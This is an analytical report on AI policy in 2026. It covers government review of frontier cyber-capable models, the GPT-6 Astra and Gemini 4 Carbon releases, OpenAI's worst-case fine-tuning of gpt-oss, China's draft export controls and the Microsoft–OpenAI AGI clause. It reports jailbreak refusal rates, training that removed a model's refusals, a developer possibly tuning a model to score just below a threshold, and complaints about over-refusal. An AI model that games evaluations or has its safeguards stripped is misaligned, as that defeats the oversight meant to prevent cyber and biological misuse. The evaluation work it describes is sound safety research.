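The threshold for a covered model is classified, and the order doesn't say whether officials must announce which models meet it. If they did, outsiders could estimate the threshold from public test scores. For example, if a model that scored 50% on a public hacking benchmark was not covered and one that scored 70% was, the threshold would probably correspond to a score between the two. More announcements would narrow the range, though the NSA may test different skills from the public benchmarks.

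Without announcements, outsiders learn little from hearing nothing about a model. In a hypothetical group of 100 new closed models, 10 cross the threshold, developers submit eight of those 10, and news gets out about four. Of the other 96 models, six cross the threshold, or about 6%. Hearing nothing about a model therefore lowers the chance that it crosses the threshold only from 10% to about 6%. That chance would fall to zero if developers submitted every model and officials announced every result.

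Outsiders also can't tell whether the threshold has changed. If officials announced more covered models next year, it could be because models had improved or because the NSA had lowered the threshold.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Publishing them could show foreign governments which attacks worry the NSA most, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons apply less to the names of covered models, because officials could publish each name and the date of the decision without revealing any test questions.

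### Who chose the early users

Trusted partners get a commercial advantage as well as better defences, so it matters who chooses them. Until June, developers mostly chose the partners themselves, although the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Project Glasswing for a time. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. One said that future releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official again denied that the government approved releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC story, includes both accounts.

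That week the White House had also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government and industry share work on finding and fixing software flaws. One of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving early users. Under the executive order, the clearinghouse only coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order mentions choosing partners only in section 3, which has developers and the government do it together. Either officials were going further than the order, or the source had confused two parts of it.

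On 21 July, days after the CNBC report, Google offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws, only to governments and trusted partners. It did not mention any government approval. It also did not publish its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Google executives called the limits "an intentional approach" to a technology that can help both attackers and defenders. The restricted model was not much more capable than the standard Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, where it found 55 flaws and the standard model found 47.

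In September, Google named its early-access scheme the Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the members as a trusted group of its cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the program gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. The members include Google's cloud customers, which suggests that the company had a large say in choosing them. It may still have shown the names to officials, as OpenAI did in June.

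### GPT-6 Astra

Astra, OpenAI's next major model after GPT-5.6, also had a limited release, but this time the company cited its own test results. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

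By 1 September, OpenAI had moved from not ruling out the Critical level to concluding that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the change to tests led by experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. GPT-5.6 Sol had built only parts of such attacks.

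Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen benchmark material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Astra's limits are therefore much better evidence of high capability than the limits on GPT-5.6, for which officials gave only an undefined comparison with Mythos.

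OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme for cyber defenders got it first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber abilities restricted to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies it declined to name, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026).

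The public version needed strong safeguards because it was the same model. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, which helps explain why OpenAI added monitoring and treated higher-risk accounts more strictly. OpenAI also warned that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work.

OpenAI more likely set the limits because of its own policy than because of a government demand. The policy requires stronger safeguards at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not mention a request from officials in its account. In June, it said publicly that the government had asked for the limits on GPT-5.6, so its silence in September is some evidence that there was no similar request. That evidence is weaker because the August framework is not public, and its confidentiality rules might affect what companies can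 disclose.

Anthropic's behaviour that week also suggests that officials were not setting a common standard. While OpenAI was adding restrictions, Anthropic released updated models that interrupted medical and biology questions 85% less often. Some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interruptions per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The two companies had different models and problems to fix, so they could have moved in opposite directions under the same rules. But customers had complained about Anthropic's refusals, which explains its change without government involvement.

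Officials may still have affected the timing or the list of testers. OpenAI had said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI would have found it hard to ignore a serious objection from those agencies.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

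Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, at first only to selected cybersecurity specialists in Fairwind. With its safeguards off, the model succeeded on 54.8% of ExploitGym's tasks, according to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*. Sol scored 24.9% in OpenAI's tests four months earlier, though the two companies may have used different conditions.

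Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* reported that Google had decided to release Gemini 4 Carbon gradually because of the risk of misuse, and that it also took part in the voluntary testing process with the US authorities. It did not report that the authorities had asked Google to limit the release. Carbon became widely available on 10 November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*.

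Carbon took 13 days to go from its first users to wider release, as had two earlier models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's 13 days ran from 30 September to 13 October, according to Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. The shared interval could reflect an unpublished two-week review, but the government's 30 days are supposed to end before trusted partners get a model. Google may just plan its releases about two weeks apart, and Astra was due to reach paying customers sooner than that.

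The public evidence suggests that company choice is the main reason for the limits on both Astra and Carbon. A leaked schedule could change that conclusion if it showed that a company postponed a planned release after officials had seen the model.

### Is the framework voluntary?

No law requires a developer to submit a model for review, and the administration says companies decide when and how to release their products. The Astra delay supports this account, because OpenAI slowed the release after its own tests and told officials afterwards.

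Critics reply that companies can't freely refuse a request if refusing is dangerous. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime. Three days later, Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) used nearly the same phrase. The fullest version of the argument is the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner. He argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI had seen them when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. He accepts that another administration might have acted against Anthropic's models too, but objects that nobody can check whether this one is using its power fairly.

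In May, before the order existed, sources at leading developers told Axios that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). This is better evidence of pressure than the critics' reading of OpenAI's motives, though the sources also wanted the government's help getting defensive tools to the people who needed them.

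The framework gives developers less protection than a licensing system would. A company with a licence knows that it may sell its product until someone revokes the licence, whereas Anthropic briefed officials before it launched Fable 5 and still had to withdraw it three days later. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that not even the administration seemed to know what safety standards would satisfy it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result could be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules.

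Large developers may also have good commercial reasons to take part. Just Security points out that companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest and argues that the order could increase the power of both the White House and industry. A developer that joins can comment on drafts, help choose early users and perhaps tell customers that the government has examined its model.

The framework is legally voluntary, but a leading developer would take a serious risk by staying out. If one declined a review, or released a model over officials' objections, and suffered no retaliation, that would be clear evidence that the framework is also voluntary in practice. No such case under the framework has become public.

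#### Smaller developers

Companies outside the meetings worry more about being left out than about being reviewed. Smaller and open-weight developers told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Others thought companies trying to catch up would benefit, since they would face fewer obstacles than the leaders.

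Both effects are possible. A bank choosing a security tool might pay more for a model that the NSA has examined, while a small software company might not care. The administration could easily reduce the first problem by publishing the framework and saying who can apply. It would have more trouble addressing the Chinese open-weight models that worry U.S. officials, because their developers have little reason to wait for an American review.

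#### Free speech

Some critics worry less about the current cyber tests than about what officials might ask for next. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government that stands between a developer and its revenue can extract concessions. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what a model may output. Londoño (2026) similarly argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that officials face few clear limits when punishing AI companies, which puts protected expression at risk.

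Conner says the administration could abuse the framework by secretly making political content rules a condition of release. He finds this easy to imagine because Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". He adds that the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to models before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

These cases are hypothetical, and the reported disputes so far have been about hacking, safeguards and customer lists. But secrecy strengthens the objection, because the public might not find out if officials made a demand about content. American courts have allowed some systems of advance approval when officials must decide quickly and a judge can review the decision. The order sets a time limit for the review but gives developers no way to appeal.

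#### A legal power to block releases

Several critics of the framework want Congress to give the government more formal power. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. California Insider reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, asked Congress to make the review compulsory because it expects large companies to cut corners. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory reporting of serious incidents and clearly defined powers to respond to them.

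The administration has already shown that it can take a model offline, using a law that Congress did not write for this purpose. A specific statute would answer that abuse of power by creating another power, but it could set out what officials must prove, how long a restriction lasts and where a company can appeal. It would help only if Congress also limited older powers. Otherwise officials could keep using export controls whenever the new procedure was inconvenient.

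A statute would also reach developers that don't volunteer. The main argument against one is that it could be slow and soon out of date. Lawmakers have already had that problem with thresholds for computer speed and training compute, and a law that specified particular cyber tests would probably become outdated even faster. Congress could avoid some of this problem by writing the procedure into law and letting a technical body update the tests.

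People also disagree about which body that should be. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that the public can question its decisions. The NSA probably knows more about advanced hacking than any civilian agency, but it is one of the least open parts of the government. A civilian agency could make the decision in public after getting classified advice from the NSA.

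### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord calls for four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
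- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It also names no government auditor or common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but has not made the accord's promises. Its chief executive attended the event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

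The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

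The accord does not limit who may use a model or let an auditor stop a release. Its value depends on whether auditors get enough access to find problems and whether boards act on what they find. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but the auditor's reports go to the company's board. In March, New York removed from its AI law a requirement to hire an independent auditor. Six companies have now promised the White House that they will meet a similar requirement, but they face no penalty if they don't.

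### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In early December, reports emerged that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and messages private. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German news report, the agency wanted only small, tightly defined teams to continue the work, in close coordination with it. The request went further than the limits on GPT-5.6 because it concerned what the companies could do with their own models.

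The request followed a discovery that neither company has made public. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was new and valid but posed no immediate danger. His confirmation is unusually good evidence of capability for a result outsiders cannot examine, because he works for neither company and has no product to sell. The White House likewise said recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

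OpenAI and Anthropic, close rivals, answered with a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and were consulting it about what to disclose and when. They did not announce a pause, and argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

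Their argument is strongest if other countries' models are close behind, because defenders then need to know quickly which codes to replace. A short pause would be easier to justify if the companies were well ahead, since each new discovery creates another secret that someone could steal. Outsiders can't judge how far ahead the companies are without knowing how hard the discovery was.

The statement is also the closest leading AI developers have come to publicly refusing a government request. The refusal may be only partial, because the companies could have accepted the smaller teams and closer coordination without saying so. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about the request, and it is too early to know whether the companies will face any consequences for continuing the research.

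## Open-weight models: gpt-oss and China's draft export controls

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in an evening because it controlled the computers that ran the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, and anyone with the right skills can train away the model's refusals.

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer therefore needs to find out what the model could do after a skilled attacker had modified it. The developer learns little from checking how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

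### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could before release. The company assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

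First, a short period of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general tests.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web and gave it expert data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. The trained model beat the human experts on long written questions about biological threats, which the original model had refused to answer, but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it scored one point higher than the company's o3 model on one and lower on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model.

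Removing material from the training data, a common safeguard, did not seem to reduce gpt-oss's ability in biology much. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology in some of the data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction.

The cyber training achieved little. The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but its score on professional-level ones did not rise by more than chance could explain and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The fine-tuned model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code in private,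 but would probably be noticed on a live network. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because less than a year later GPT-5.6 Sol completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in most of its attempts.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model was below the High level in biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close.

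### Weaknesses in the case for release

The first conclusion relied heavily on comparing gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. Three weeks earlier, though, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High, even though the agent's scores were close to o3's. OpenAI could fairly answer that the agent had more tools and that gpt-oss fell short of experts on laboratory protocols. But it had released the agent with monitoring and filters in case the tests were wrong. It had no such protection with gpt-oss, which was a reason to be more cautious about a borderline result.

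While OpenAI was still testing, two Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out and did about as well in biology as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This made the second conclusion, that gpt-oss added little, easier to reach. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the Chinese models, so it probably understated what an attacker could already get from them, which also supports that conclusion.

A series of such releases can still add up to a large increase in danger, so Wallace and colleagues warned developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

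OpenAI also sought outside criticism of its method from METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. One result was a new test built from protocols that scientists had used themselves and that were not online, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

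OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop using one protocol test, ProtocolQA, in its thresholds because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.
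- They wanted to know how much an open model could add by answering the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

The last reply is correct about the tests but does not address the reviewers' concern. Closed models answered the questions because most of the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. They would refuse someone building a weapon more often, so an open model with its refusals removed would help that person more than these scores suggest.

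OpenAI did all this under its own policy. The training run used 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At 10^15 operations per second, about the chip's top speed in a common number format, that comes to 7.6×10^24 FLOP, so the model was probably below the EU's threshold of 10^25. American developers still decide for themselves whether to publish weights, and the White House framework excludes open models. China now produces many of the leading open-weight models, and its government began to take a formal part in these decisions in October 2026.

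### What China proposes to control

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), includes 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

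The banned group includes AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or defence systems, and AI agents for use in such systems. It also includes large models trained on China's "core data", according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). AI that helps people find software flaws would need only a licence, presumably because defenders use it too.

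A licence would also be necessary for the core technology of the most advanced large models. This means the weights and also unpublished source code, designs and training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train the model, the same figure as in California's law.
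- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model is among the world's top ten on a public ranking of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure.

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2×10^25 FLOP. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they favour very large models that use a small share of their parameters for each token. One of the four is named Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which by the usual convention means it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. If training compute is estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

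The parameter threshold is therefore the one that currently matters, but it is a crude measure of capability. A developer could stay just under 2 trillion parameters and train the model for longer. The threshold may also soon be outdated. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

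The ranking threshold is even looser. It doesn't specify who does the ranking, and a cheap model could qualify because many people use it. The fact that a Chinese model needs a licence would therefore be little evidence of its capability unless we also knew which threshold it had crossed.

### Why the draft leaves out online access

Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface without a Chinese export licence, because they would receive the model's output but not its weights. The commerce ministry said, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

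| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Full model on the company's own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Weights handed to a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |
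| Weights published for anyone to download | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

In June the US Commerce Department had taken nearly the opposite position by requiring a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers. The Chinese approach fits the ordinary meaning of "export" better, and it lets companies earn money abroad without revealing how their models work. It does less to prevent misuse, which the ministry gave as a main reason for the controls. A hacker abroad could still ask a restricted model for help online, although the company running it could watch for such requests and close the account.

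The treatment of open models also looks odd if the aim is to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. A developer would need an ordinary licence to sell the weights to one foreign bank, but would qualify for an automatic one to publish them for everyone. This treatment makes more sense as industrial policy, because published weights attract developers around the world to Chinese models, while the unpublished training code and methods, which a rival would need to build the next model, stay under control. ChinaTalk classes the rules on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. In KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), the analyst Lian Jye Su instead saw a response to Western countries' own demands for control over key technologies.

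Exporters would still need the automatic licence, and the government could later make it harder to get. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before they export anything on the draft list, a requirement that lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It covers sales and licensing of the technology and any change that puts it under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects the foreign-control provision to Manus, an agent startup that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed.

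Registration does not appear to have held back open releases so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state-media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and published models within a week. The process can therefore be quick for well-known companies, but these cases don't show how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final list seems to have followed by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

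### How far open models are behind

The gpt-oss tests give one measure of the gap. With OpenAI's best efforts to bring out its biology skills, an open model matched o3 on SecureBio's tests less than four months after o3's release. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's 2026 estimate put a leading open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. If that lag stays the same, open models should match the restricted closed models on UK AISI's tests at about these times:

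| Closed model | First limited release | Open-weight equivalent expected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | February to May 2027 |

These projected dates could be too early for writing exploits, where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of older models. Running Kimi K3 on ExploitGym and UK AISI's simulated networks, with the same budget and its refusals removed, would directly test the first row.

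### What a restriction achieves once a similar model is public

Limiting a closed model can keep an ability from attackers only until an open model has it too. GPT-5.6's limited release lasted 13 days, well under the 4 to 7 months, so the limit could have denied attackers an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. The June controls on Fable 5 were less justified, at least for the flaws in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws.

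A restriction may still have some effect, because not everyone who can download a model can run it. OpenAI compressed most of gpt-oss to 4.25 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 2 trillion parameters would take up about 1.06 terabytes and need fourteen 80-gigabyte chips just to hold it. A criminal group could rent those, but a casual attacker probably would not. However, the developer of a closed model can no longer monitor attackers who switch to their own copy of an open one.

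Outsiders can also infer less from a restriction when a comparable open model exists. Suppose a closed model can complete 80 of 100 attacks and the best open model can complete 70 of those 80. If officials restrict the closed model, they may be right that it is dangerous, but they are keeping at most ten extra attacks from anyone able to run the open one. The restriction could therefore be good evidence that the closed model is highly capable, but not that it would give attackers much uplift. If the open model could complete all 80, officials who understood this would need some other reason to act, such as distrust of the company.

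### Whether rules should exempt open models

The practical argument for an exemption is that governments cannot enforce limits on files that people have already copied. The United States has even less power over models that Chinese companies publish from China. The US government reasoned the same way about computers in 1999, and the argument holds for models that are already public.

Open weights are also valuable for research. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot because it could download and test them without asking their makers. Outsiders could not do that with Mythos Preview, so they spent months arguing over Anthropic's claims.

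A rule that burdened open models would also reduce competition by leaving companies that use them more dependent on a few large suppliers. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to a report that two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives published in November 2026. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) adds that customers can adapt open models to their own data. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

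The case against exempting open models is that publication can't be reversed, so review beforehand is the government's only chance to act on a danger. The enforcement argument doesn't overcome this objection for a new American model, which the government can control before publication as easily as any other. The EU makes no general exception for powerful open models, and its systemic-risk rules cover Meta's Llama 3 405B. China's draft at least requires developers to tell the government first.

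One compromise would require worst-case tests like OpenAI's before anyone publishes a model with capabilities near those of the best open models. The cost would be modest for a company that can train such a model, but heavier for a university. An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, so it would reduce the danger only to the extent that American open models were ahead of Chinese ones.

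The House report targets Chinese models, though it is sometimes read as an argument against open models. Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China spent seven months examining the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They urged the government to ban these models from federal systems and contract work and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Because these measures limit use, governments can enforce them on their own agencies and contractors even without control over the weights. They would apply to weak and strong Chinese models alike, so they don't indicate how capable a model is.

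The report is more convincing about how widely Americans use these models than about the harm they do. In August, 60% of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure probably overstates use across the whole economy, because OpenRouter's customers are likely to be more price-sensitive than most, but it also leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own computers. On harm, the report warns of problems that ordinary security tests might miss. Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy" and notes that the same could be true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' output as untrusted, a sensible precaution with a model from any country.

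Limits on American models may push customers towards Chinese ones. In July the House Committee on Homeland Security asked whether companies and cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese alternatives. The November report proposed a national programme to build American open-weight models. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the programme would include public computing power and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. Developers could then use the closed models to train open ones, which the report accuses Chinese companies of doing without permission. That could give American firms a domestic alternative, but it would also reduce the number of months that restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from the public.

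## Contracts that restrict AI models: Microsoft and OpenAI, the Pentagon and Anthropic

Some limits on AI models come from contracts. Until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on how capable that technology became. The Pentagon and Anthropic have spent most of 2026 in court over what the military may do with Claude. Meta's licences for its Llama models depend partly on how many users a customer has and where the customer is based.

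### Artificial general intelligence in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to use its technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI's board decided that the company had built such a system, Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models but get no rights to the new one. The exclusion was meant to keep AGI under the control of OpenAI's non-profit board.

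The charter's definition left the board a lot of discretion, since it does not say whether physical work counts or how to measure "most". In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed in 2023 on a financial test. OpenAI would pass it once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired later reported that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to say it had passed.

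Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it depends on much more than capability. If three developers had equally good systems, competition might keep them all far below $100 billion, while a weaker system with no rivals might reach it. The test makes more sense as protection for an investor, because it let Microsoft keep its access until OpenAI could afford to repay it.

In October 2025 the companies ended the board's power to decide alone that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to them. Verification would still have ended the exclusivity of those rights and Microsoft's position as the only cloud company offering OpenAI's API.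 It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030, and, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the sharing of revenue.

The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement meant to simplify the partnership. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone. Fixed dates have replaced the test of capability, with Microsoft holding a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and OpenAI paying it royalties through 2030. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider.

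### What a declaration of AGI would have shown

Under each version of the clause, OpenAI stood to gain commercially, and Microsoft to lose, if people accepted that OpenAI had reached AGI. A declaration by OpenAI would therefore have been weak evidence that it had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI would have declared AGI 90% of the time if it had reached it and 45% of the time if it had not. If the chance of AGI was 10% beforehand, a declaration would raise it only to 18%. The absence of a declaration would lower it to 2%, because a company with so much to gain would usually have declared AGI if it had reached it.

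OpenAI also had reasons to stay silent even if it believed it had AGI. It relied on Microsoft's computers and money, and a disputed declaration could have led to a lawsuit or an embarrassing rejection by the panel, so its silence was probably less informative than in the example.

Microsoft's agreement would have been much better evidence that AGI had been reached than OpenAI's declaration, because Microsoft would have been giving up valuable rights. But Microsoft also owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025), and news of AGI might have raised the value of that stake. A panel with no money at risk would have been more reliable than either company, but it would have started work only after OpenAI made a declaration, so the lack of a verdict was not evidence about whether AGI had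 been reached.

No AGI declaration became public before the clause ended. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it welcomed people to "the AGI era". By then, it could say this without losing anything, and no one was required to check the claim.

### Why Anthropic kept two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Most of what is known about their later dispute with Anthropic comes from court records, especially the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The order uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, the Department of War.

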